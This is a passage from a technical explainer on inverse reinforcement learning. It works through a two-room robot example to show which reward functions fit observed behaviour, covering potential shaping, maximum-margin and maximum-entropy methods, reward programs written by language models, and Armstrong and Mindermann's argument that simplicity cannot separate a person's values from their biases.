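| 0 | 0 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| 12.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.41 | 8.41 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −4 |

The second row is the Kitchen reward and the third is the shaped reward. All the compatible rewards differ by potential shaping, since changing v adds a shaping term with the opposite sign. Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the action value, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. A robot that leaves Desk may like walking to the Kitchen or being there, and we can infer only the total from its button presses.

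Econometricians proved this result first. Kang credits it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, whose 2002 proof is for dynamic discrete choice, the econometric model equivalent to soft-optimal IRL.

Skalse and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the next state, which adds S′-redistribution to the ambiguity. They prove that two such rewards give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for Boltzmann-rational agents, whose formula uses action values without the randomness bonuses. But an observer may infer different rewards from the same action probabilities, depending on which kind of agent they assume. In the two rooms, the inferred rewards happen to agree because the robot is equally decisive in both.

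A noisier agent reveals more about its reward function only because its noise depends on the reward. A robot that follows the optimal policy but presses a random button on 10% of its steps would reveal nothing extra, because it would make serious mistakes as often as minor ones.

Noise also helps when the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room. From the optimal robot's policy, the observer could tell only that the Kitchen's reward is at least as high as the Desk's. For the soft-optimal robot, the log-odds of the better button are 0.9(y − x)/λ, so a 71% rate at temperature 1 means that the Kitchen's reward is higher by 1. Kang states that, in general, state-only rewards are determined up to a constant if and only if the only shaping terms that depend on the state alone are those that come from a constant potential. The two-room example meets this condition because the buttons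 lead to different rooms, so any difference in potential would make the shaping term depend on the button.

### Rewards that agree only on the best policy

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still assign different values to every other policy. Suppose we change the Kitchen reward so that pressing "go" in the Kitchen gives −1 instead of 1. The observed policy still has values of 9 and 10, and leaving the Kitchen is now even worse, so the observed policy is still the only optimal one.

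Compare two poor policies for a robot that starts at Desk: one paces between the rooms forever, and the other never leaves Desk. Under the Kitchen reward, pacing is worth 4.7 and staying is worth 0. Under the fined reward, pacing is worth −4.7 and staying is worth 0. If a training algorithm never found the optimal policy and an engineer had to choose between these two, an engineer using the fined reward would wrongly choose the one that stays at Desk.

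Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same way if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. We can test this in the two rooms by working out how much value the robot loses if it presses the wrong button once and then returns to the observed policy. Shaping doesn't affect these losses, and scaling multiplies them all by the same number. Two rewards therefore rank all policies alike if their losses are in the same proportion:

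| Reward | Loss at Desk | Loss in the Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Indicator | 1 | 1 |
| Fined | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The fined reward fails the test. Surprisingly, the indicator reward passes, even though it only rewards the robot for doing what it already does. In this building, it equals the Kitchen reward multiplied by 10/9 and shaped with a potential of 10/9 in the Kitchen. They match this way only because mistakes in the two rooms are equally bad under the Kitchen reward. The indicator reward makes mistakes equally bad for every policy it reproduces, so in general it ranks the other policies differently from the agent's true reward.

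Skalse and Abate turn this kind of test into a measure of distance between rewards. In one version, they replace each reward with the gains and losses from single deviations, which removes the effects of shaping and S′-redistribution. They then divide each result by its overall size, which removes the effect of scaling, and measure the distance between the two. The distance is zero if and only if the rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that an agent trained on one reward does not lose much of the other.

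The rewards compatible with an optimal agent's policy are generally far more varied than those compatible with a noisy agent's. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the rewards that share the same optimal policies. To construct one, one can choose any value for each state, set the reward for each best action to produce those values, and give every other action any reward low enough to make it worse overall than the best action. In the two rooms, this leaves four free choices, since the two values can be any numbers and the two losses (how much worse the other action is in each room) can be any positive numbers. A soft-optimal policy fixes the losses and leaves only the values free. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment, except one with one state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

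Even this conclusion requires the agent to use every action tied for best. Otherwise, a policy of going to the Kitchen and staying there also fits a reward of zero everywhere, and an agent trained on that reward might do anything. If the observer knows that the robot would sometimes use any equally good button, the fact that it never uses the others is evidence that they are worse, and Ng and Russell's inequality becomes strict, y > x.

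For a reward that will be used in the same environment with the same discount factor, the results are:

| Observed policy | Compatible rewards share the optimal policies? | Compatible rewards rank all policies alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational | yes | yes |
| Optimal, using every tied action | yes | usually not |
| Optimal, possibly omitting tied actions | not always | usually not |

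Retraining on any reward inferred from a noisy agent is therefore safe in the original environment if the assumption about the noise is correct. Retraining on a reward inferred from an optimal agent that uses every tied action is safe if training finds an optimal policy. Both guarantees also assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Skalse and colleagues also consider an observer who sees only the agent's trajectories. A noisy agent tries every action, so it reveals its policy in every state it can reach. An optimal robot that starts in the Kitchen and never leaves reveals nothing about what it would do at Desk. A reward function that gives 12 for every step at Desk would still fit the robot's trajectories if it also gave −100 for leaving the Kitchen, because the value of leaving would be at most −100 + 0.9 × 120 = 8, compared with 10 for staying.

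### Continuous states and actions

Most of these proofs assume finite sets of states and actions, but a robot arm has a continuous range of positions and forces. Two works from 2026 extend the result for soft-optimal agents. In Kang's version, states may be continuous but the set of actions is finite, and two bounded rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term with a bounded potential.

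*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers continuous actions too, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The potential can differ from step to step but must be zero after the last one. If the observer sees only the distribution of trajectories, the reward can also change on events that have probability zero. For example, a continuously varying force has zero probability of taking one exact value, so the reward for that value could be any bounded amount without affecting behaviour.

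The paper also shows that adding a term to any reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged if an agent with that term as its entire reward would be indifferent between all its actions in every state. When a reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and energy use, this condition can be used to identify any combinations of weights that have no effect on behaviour. The paper proves that these combinations depend on the features and the environment, not on the agent's true weights.

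### Using the reward somewhere else

The guarantees fail if the reward is used with a different discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, shaping the Kitchen reward with a potential of −200 in the Kitchen and 0 at Desk gives a reward of −180 for "go" at Desk and 21 for "wait" in the Kitchen. Going to the Kitchen and staying there is then worth −180 + 0.9 × 210 = 9 from Desk, as before. If the same shaped reward is used with a discount factor of 0.89, this is worth about −10, and the robot does better by staying at Desk for 0. Under the original Kitchen reward, the robot would still go to the Kitchen.

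A slight change in the environment can do the same. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1,000 for getting through the sticky door and −4,000 for failing. If the door works 80% of the time, the expected reward per attempt is zero. If it works 79% of the time, the expected reward is −50, a loss greater than the value of the Kitchen, so the robot stays at Desk.

These numbers are extreme, but no amount of data about the original policy rules them out. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some compatible rewards are as far apart in the new environment as rewards can be, or arbitrarily close to it. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. At the maximum distance, two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. These theorems describe the worst case. A learning algorithm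 that is biased towards small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose rewards of 1,000 and −4,000 when zero fits equally well, but that bias comes from the algorithm, not the agent's behaviour.

Ordinary rewards can also fail when the environment changes a lot. After the electrician's swap, for example, "go" keeps the robot in place. An observer who has stored each reward as a table of rooms and buttons now trains the robot again:

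| Reward | Best behaviour after the swap, from Desk | Kitchen reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | moves to the Kitchen and stays | 9 |
| Shaped | stays at Desk | 0 |
| Indicator | stays at Desk | 0 |
| Fined | paces between the rooms | 4.7 |

The shaped reward gives 4.5 for pressing "go" at Desk. Before the swap, pressing it moved the robot to the Kitchen, but now the robot stays at Desk and receives 4.5 at every step. Staying there is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. If the robot moves to the Kitchen instead, the best it can do is come straight back, which is worth only 36.9 in total. The shaped, indicator and Kitchen rewards all ranked every policy the same way before the swap, but only the Kitchen reward still leads the robot to the Kitchen, because it depends on the room and not on the button pressed.

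The shaped reward would also still work after the rewiring if the observer had stored it by transition, that is, by current room and next room. Moving from Desk to the Kitchen would still give a reward of 4.5, whichever button the robot used, and staying in the Kitchen would still give 0.5. The robot would press "wait" at Desk and "go" in the Kitchen, and the values would again be 9 and 5. The shaping terms cancel along any path, so they cannot change the best policy in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. A table that stores rewards by room and button loses this property because it replaces the potential of the next room with its average under the old wiring.

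Storing rewards by transition does not remove the ambiguity. Before the swap, pressing "wait" never moved the robot from the Desk to the Kitchen, so its behaviour can't show what reward that transition should have. The observer can assume that only the rooms matter, but someone who liked pressing "go" for its own sake could have produced the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a compatible reward function can give each action any expected reward. The swap changes the probabilities for both buttons in both rooms, so without further assumptions the old policy places no limit on what the robot should do afterwards.

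## Ways to choose among the rewards that fit

An observer who needs a single reward function can add an assumption or gather more information. With an assumption, such as "only the room matters", the observer can select a reward without further observation, but the agent's behaviour usually can't show whether the assumption is true. More information, such as the agent's behaviour in a second environment, can rule out rewards that fitted before. The observer can also keep the whole set of compatible rewards.

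### Maximum margin

A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, so Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. For each state, their method computes how much value the agent would lose by taking the best alternative action once. It then chooses the reward that maximises the sum of these losses. Doubling every reward would double the losses, so the observer must limit the size of the rewards in advance. Cao and colleagues note that this search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

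In the two-room building, let x again be the reward for a step that begins at Desk, and y the reward for a step that begins in the Kitchen. Pressing the wrong button once loses 0.9 × (y − x) in either room. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method chooses x = −1 and y = 1. If they must lie between 0 and 1, it chooses the Kitchen reward.

Both choices send the robot to the Kitchen, but the strength of the preference comes from the limits, not from the robot's behaviour. Suppose each trip between the rooms now reduces the reward by 12 units. Under the Kitchen reward, moving was worth only 9 more than staying at Desk, so the robot now stays. Under the other reward, moving was worth 18 more, so the robot still moves.

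The choice can be worse if the reward may depend on the button. If the observer again keeps rewards between −1 and 1 and makes the smaller of the two losses as large as possible, the inferred reward is 1 for each observed button and −1 for each of the others, which is the indicator reward with a penalty added.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also repeats a 2010 criticism that margin methods require the demonstration to be clearly better than the alternatives. The robot that presses the better button 71% of the time does not meet this requirement, because no reward with a positive margin in both rooms makes its policy optimal.

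### Feature matching and maximum entropy

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. In the two rooms, there could be a single feature that is 1 when a step begins in the Kitchen and 0 otherwise. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under this assumption, a policy's expected reward is the weights multiplied by its expected discounted feature counts. A learner with the same counts as the demonstrator therefore gets the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

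Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy the learner has tried so far. It trains a new policy on those weights and stops when the demonstrator no longer clearly outperforms the learner's policies. If weights are capped at 1 and the learner begins by staying at the Desk, the algorithm gives the Kitchen a weight of 1, trains the learner to go there and stops. Any positive weight would fit the behaviour equally well. If the learner began by going to the Kitchen, it would already match the perfect robot's count of 9, and the algorithm would stop without choosing a weight.

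Matching the counts does not even settle the policy. Starting from Desk, the 71% robot makes 6.4 discounted visits to the Kitchen. So does a robot that leaves Desk on only about 20% of its steps but never leaves the Kitchen. Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method chooses, among all policies with the right counts, the one whose actions are most random:

maximise E[ Σ −γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], subject to learner's counts = demonstrator's counts

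The word "causal" means that the method measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows at the time. To solve the problem, the method attaches a weight θ to the constraint for each feature. For fixed weights, the best policy is the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1 for a reward of θ times the features, so the weights act as a reward function. The method then repeatedly adjusts them:

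θ ← θ + α × (demonstrator's counts − learner's counts)

Here α is a small step size. If the learner visits the Kitchen too rarely, the Kitchen's weight rises. Gleave and Toyer prove that the same step makes the demonstrations more probable under the soft-optimal model. This second interpretation lets engineers replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

For the 71% robot, a weight of 0 makes the learner press both buttons equally often and gives a count of 4.5, which is too low. A weight of 2 gives 7.7, which is too high. The counts match at a weight of 1, so the method recovers the Kitchen reward exactly.

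It succeeds because the robot is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and cares only about the Kitchen. The robot that leaves Desk on 20% of its steps also gets a weight of 1, although the resulting policy is very different from the robot's own. For the perfect robot, no finite weight produces a count of 9, so the weight keeps growing.

Maximum entropy breaks ties between policies, not between reward functions as Gleave and Toyer describe. All the rewards compatible with a given soft-optimal policy produce that same policy, so its entropy can't be used to choose among them. If each button in each room has its own feature, the method reproduces the robot's policy, but the final weights depend on the starting weights. Weights that start at zero end at about 0.47 for waiting in the Kitchen, −0.47 for waiting at Desk and almost zero for "go" in either room.

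An older version of the method measures the randomness of whole trajectories, including randomness that comes from the environment. Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail, using the example of a shortcut that leads half the time to a goal worth 1 and half the time to a loss of 100. The older version treats the agent as able to secure the good outcome by giving up log 2 in reward, so it can predict that the agent takes the shortcut when a safe path is better.

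### Fixing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward of one action in each state. Kang proves that the agent's policy then determines all the other rewards, a result that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar. Call the chosen action a₀ and set its reward to 0. Its action value is then just the expected discounted value of the next state. For a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1, the action value also equals V(s) + log π(a₀ | s). Equating the two gives

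V(s) = γ E[ V(s′) | s, a₀ ] − log π(a₀ | s)

The only unknown is V, and the equation has exactly one solution. Once the observer knows V, the action probabilities give every other reward.

If the observer sets the reward for "wait" to 0 in both rooms, the 71% robot has V(Desk) = 12.4 and V(Kitchen) = 3.4. The reward for "go" is then 9 at the Desk and −9 in the Kitchen. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any preference between actions. The choice is harmless in the original building, but predictions for a new building depend on whether the reward for "wait" really is 0 in both rooms.

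The table shows the reward each rule selects, and whether a robot retrained on that reward after the electrician's swap still goes from Desk to the Kitchen. The maximum-margin rewards come from the perfect robot, and the others come from the 71% robot.

| Rule | Desk, go | Desk, wait | Kitchen, wait | Kitchen, go | Goes to the Kitchen after the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, reward by room | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
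| Maximum margin, reward by room and button | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Maximum entropy, Kitchen feature only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Maximum entropy, four features | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.47 | −0.02 | no |
| "Wait" fixed at 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | no |
| "Go" fixed at 0 | 0 | −0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | no |

The rules that succeed are the ones that assume only the room matters. Neither the margin nor the entropy makes the difference.

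Adversarial IRL, a 2017 method, builds this assumption into a neural network. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward for the state and a shaping term. Kang shows that even a perfectly trained classifier's score gives only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly. Separating the reward from the shaping term requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, exact convergence and enough links between states. Cao and colleagues define two states as linked if the agent could have reached either of them from the same state, and require chains of links to connect all the states. For example, if every press takes a robot from one floor to the other, the floors are not linked. The observer can then add c to the reward on one floor and subtract c/γ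 on the other without changing the robot's behaviour.

### Observing the agent in a second environment

Cao and colleagues prove that observing soft-optimal behaviour in two settings can identify the reward up to a constant. The reward and the temperature must be the same in both settings, and the observer must know the temperature, the transition probabilities and the discount factors. Each setting alone leaves a shaping term undetermined. A wrong reward can survive both only if its difference from the true reward is a shaping term in each. The settings must therefore be "value-distinguishing", which means that

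w(s) − γ E[ w(s′) ] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[ w̃(s′) ] for every state and action

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second setting.

The electrician's swap meets this condition, and so does any change in the discount factor in the two-room building. Before the swap, a soft-optimal robot behaves identically with the Kitchen reward and the shaped reward from the previous section. Afterwards, it presses "wait" at Desk 71% of the time with the Kitchen reward, but presses "go" more than 99.9% of the time with the shaped reward.

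The condition fails if the robot cannot influence where it goes. Suppose both buttons always lead to Kitchen in one building and to Desk in the other. The observer learns which button the robot likes in each room but nothing about which room it prefers. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the equations barely determine the reward, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in it.

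A deadline can replace a second environment. With one press left and no payoff at the end, a soft-optimal robot considers only the immediate reward. With two presses left, it also considers which room it will be in next. Comparing its behaviour at the two moments separates the immediate reward from the future one. Cao and colleagues prove that this comparison identifies any reward that does not change over time, up to a constant, if the deadline is far enough away (two presses are enough in the two rooms) and the agent's actions have varied enough effects.

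Some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. Feedback from one grid yields a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback from the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Villin and colleagues give the first guarantees on how many demonstrations it takes to learn a transferable reward for methods that choose the environments as they go. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified.

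### Choosing tasks for the demonstrator

An observer who can set the tasks can learn a lot even from an optimal demonstrator. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into a part the agent knows, which belongs to the task, such as parking a car, and a part it has to infer, which covers the person's lasting concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two.

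If the agent can choose any task for the person to demonstrate, it can find the hidden part of the reward by adding known penalties. Suppose a person values a step in the Kitchen 0.3 more than a step at the Desk, and the agent knows only that the difference is between −1 and 1. The agent asks the person to choose between staying in the Kitchen for good and moving to the Desk for good. The person stays, so the difference is at least 0. When the agent adds a penalty of 0.5 to each step in the Kitchen, the person leaves, so the difference is at most 0.5. When the penalty is 0.25, the person stays, so the difference is at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, so ten demonstrations narrow it to a width of about 0.002. With more rooms, the agent can run all the searches at once, because each demonstration shows what the person would do from every room. The number of demonstrations needed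 therefore grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and not with the number of rooms.

Usually the agent cannot choose its tasks, so in the second version of the problem it proposes a policy for each task it is given. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is "surprised" and demonstrates what to do. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every reward still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each demonstration rules out the half of the ellipsoid where the agent's policy would have been better than the demonstrated one, and the agent then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the other half.

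If the hidden reward consists of d numbers, each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). A small region around the true reward always survives, so the shrinking must stop. The total number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

no matter how many tasks there are or how awkward they are. With ten unknown numbers and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,570. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm has a number of surprises at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

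The bound does not guarantee that the agent identifies the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent knows the reward to within ε once no possible task could surprise it, but an agent that does not choose its tasks cannot make this happen. The bound also limits the number of surprises but not the harm each one does, and it assumes that a person notices every surprise.

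### Keeping every compatible reward

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) estimate the whole set of compatible rewards, which they call the feasible reward set. For the perfect robot with a reward that depends only on the room, the set contains every reward with y ≥ x. Anyone using the set can then choose a reward from it to suit their purpose.

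Metelli and colleagues count an estimated set as accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimate, and the reverse also holds. They consider tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, with rewards between −1 and 1. The observer can try any action and ask what the demonstrator would do in any state. To reach this accuracy with a failure probability of at most δ, every algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to

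H³SA ( log(1/δ) + S ) / ε²

Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore requires four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task requires about eight times as many.

Small errors in the estimated environment cause only small errors in the set of rewards that fit. Metelli and colleagues prove with counterexamples that this can fail under three common assumptions: that the reward depends only on the state, that it does not change over time, or that it has a minimum margin. Suppose two buttons lead to Kitchen 51% and 50% of the time, and otherwise to Desk, and a robot chooses the first. With a state-only reward, the observer concludes that Kitchen is at least as good as Desk. If the observer wrongly estimates the 51% as 49%, it concludes the opposite. The state-only assumption, which helped the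 robot after the swap, therefore makes the result more sensitive to errors about the environment.

An observer working from recorded data cannot ask about states the demonstrator never visited. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore estimates two sets. The smaller contains rewards that fit whatever happens outside the data, and the larger contains every reward the data cannot rule out. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), no algorithm can learn tighter inner and outer limits on the feasible set from such data.

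Imperfect demonstrators can make the set smaller. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. Suppose one robot stays at Desk forever, and the observer knows that this is at most 9 worse than the best policy. Going to the Kitchen is worth 9 × (y − x) more than staying, so y − x is at most 1. The perfect robot's behaviour could never provide this upper limit. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of rewards that fit all the demonstrators never grows as more are added, and that with sufficient coverage none of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal. However, the limits must be correct, and the observer can't learn them from the behaviour alone.

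Bayesian IRL replaces the set with a probability distribution. The observer starts with prior probabilities for the possible rewards and updates them according to how well each reward predicts the behaviour. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, their relative probability never changes. An observer who initially considers the Kitchen reward twice as likely as the shaped reward will still do so after a million button presses in the original building. The distribution makes the remaining uncertainty explicit, but any preference between compatible rewards comes from the prior. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated the method only in fairly simple environments.

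### Rewards written as code

If rewards are readable, a person may be able to choose between those that fit the data equally well. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions as short Python programs. The model writes a first set of programs from examples of expert and random behaviour. The system scores each program by how well it separates expert states from the rest, using the adversarial IRL objective. It then gives the model the states that a program scored wrongly and prompts it to revise the program, usually for up to 100 rounds. The system can also train an agent on the best program and use the agent's behaviour as new negative examples.

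Sapora and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, on four simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and on three tasks in an Android clock app. With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs perfectly separated expert states from the others on all the BabyAI tasks. The table compares agents trained on these programs with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an imitation method given 2,000 expert trajectories per BabyAI task and 200 in MuJoCo. The GRACE results for MuJoCo use the better of two language models.

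| Test | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, multi-task (success rate) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| BabyAI, open a door given its location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| BabyAI, open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| MuJoCo Ant (average return) | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 |
| MuJoCo Humanoid (average return) | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 |

Training on the programs can work better than training on the true reward because the programs also give credit for partial progress, which makes learning easier. Sapora and colleagues state that GRACE matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks, but it does worse than GAIL on Humanoid. They suggest that the language model struggles with the long lists of numbers that describe the Humanoid's body.

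Separating expert states from others is not enough to identify the reward. On a task that requires opening two doors in order, the system often wrote a program that ignored the order. On a sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Someone reading the code could notice either mistake, but correcting it required a new negative example. The program for setting a timer gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, and includes a comment that the timer need not be running. A reader can see that choice and ask the user whether it is right.

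Even this benefit depends on readable inputs. The program for Hopper, a one-legged body in MuJoCo, gives bonuses for negative values of features 0 and 1 and positive values of feature 5, because expert states tend to have those values. Every line is clear, but the program describes how the expert's states differ from the learner's, and a reader can't infer a goal from it.

The language model is more likely to write some compatible rewards than others, because it writes the kinds of programs that people write. This tendency works like a Bayesian prior, and it would exist even if nobody read the code. Readability itself does not reduce the number of compatible rewards. For example, "give 1 in the Kitchen" and "give 1 for the usual button" are equally easy to read, and choosing between them takes someone who knows what the robot is for.

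## Inferring rewards from people who make mistakes

The methods described so far require the observer to know how a demonstrator's reward leads to behaviour, and with people the observer is usually wrong about this. Someone who wants to quit smoking may still smoke every day, and an observer who assumes people are roughly rational will conclude that this person prefers to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to point out that a model can predict someone's actions well and still be wrong about what they value. Random slips average out over many observations, but a bias such as temptation does not, because it pushes choices in the same direction every time.

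### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

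Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. This is true because, for any policy π, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Suppose a person in the two-room building goes to the Kitchen and stays there. They may like the Kitchen and plan well, or they may hate it and plan so badly that they end up there anyway. Watching a soft-optimal robot in a second building helped identify its reward, but watching the person in a second building doesn't identify theirs, because an unknown planner could return any policy there too.

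An assistant that has to act without knowing the reward cannot guarantee low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof compares any reward with its negative. The policy's regret under the first is the best possible value minus its own value, and its regret under the second is its own value minus the worst possible value. These regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst values, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. In the two-room building, an assistant that starts at Desk can collect between 0 and 9 of the Kitchen reward. Collecting 9 gives it a regret of 0 if the person likes the Kitchen and 9 if they dislike it equally strongly. Collecting 4.5 gives it a regret of 4.5 in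 either case.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Learning algorithms face a similar problem whenever many explanations fit the data, and they usually solve it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of an object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any deterministic policy, tell us nothing about what the person wants, and are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

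- an indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy for every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the indicator reward
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the indicator reward.

The table applies these pairs, along with the sensible pair and its reversal, to the person who goes to the Kitchen and stays there. The last column shows how much of the Kitchen reward an assistant starting at Desk would collect by maximising the reward in each row, assuming that the Kitchen reward is the person's real reward.

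| Planner | Desk, go | Desk, wait | Kitchen, wait | Kitchen, go | Kitchen reward the assistant collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 9 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimises the discounted sum | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The greedy pair does well here only because this person makes no mistakes. If they made mistakes, each one would count as a goal under the indicator reward, and the assistant would repeat it.

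All three degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the minimum complexity of a compatible pair. A program that outputs a compatible p and R becomes a program for π with one more short instruction, "apply p to R", so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few lines of code, so it is only slightly more complex than π.

The degenerate pairs are almost as short as the sensible pair, even though, as noted earlier, the Kitchen reward is much shorter than a table of the policy in a building with a hundred rooms. The shortest program for the policy contains the Kitchen reward and a planner, and computes the policy from them. The degenerate pairs can use this program instead of a table.

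Reversing both parts of a pair also adds almost no complexity. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), the observed policy. Two added minus signs turn a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R). Every sensible account of a person therefore has an alternative of nearly the same complexity, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is as bad at getting it as the original account says they are good at getting what they want.

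### How strong the argument is

The proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the operations that build the degenerate and reversed pairs add at most a small constant to a program's length. Ordinary languages should meet this requirement, since the greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison. A language designed to make the sensible pair short would not help the observer, because its designer would already have to know the sensible pair.

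Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, since one part of each is trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex does exclude them, but still allows a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy planner in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the indifferent planner with zero reward is still among the best pairs under measures that count running time.

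Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proof, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this step of the argument with examples. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one anchoring experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include such differences. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people give conflicting answers about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. If the observed policy doesn't settle these questions, a sensible pair needs extra information that does, which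 makes its description longer.

The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion, that a preference for simplicity can't identify the right pair, holds either way. If the conjecture is true, the degenerate pairs are simpler than the sensible one. If it is false, the sensible pair is only as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own reversal.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They add that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observed behaviour alone, and compare this limit to David Hume's claim that how things ought to be doesn't follow from how they are.

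Looking inside the agent might provide some of the missing information. In an example from the paper's appendix, a poker player holds a very strong hand that loses only if the opponent has one particular pair of cards, and she calls the bet. She may want the money and have worked out that the opponent probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he does. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read her algorithm, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she expects to win, or from the opponent's manner and calls when she expects to lose. Even then, we would have to know that the part of her algorithm labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance.

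### How accurate the behavioural model must be

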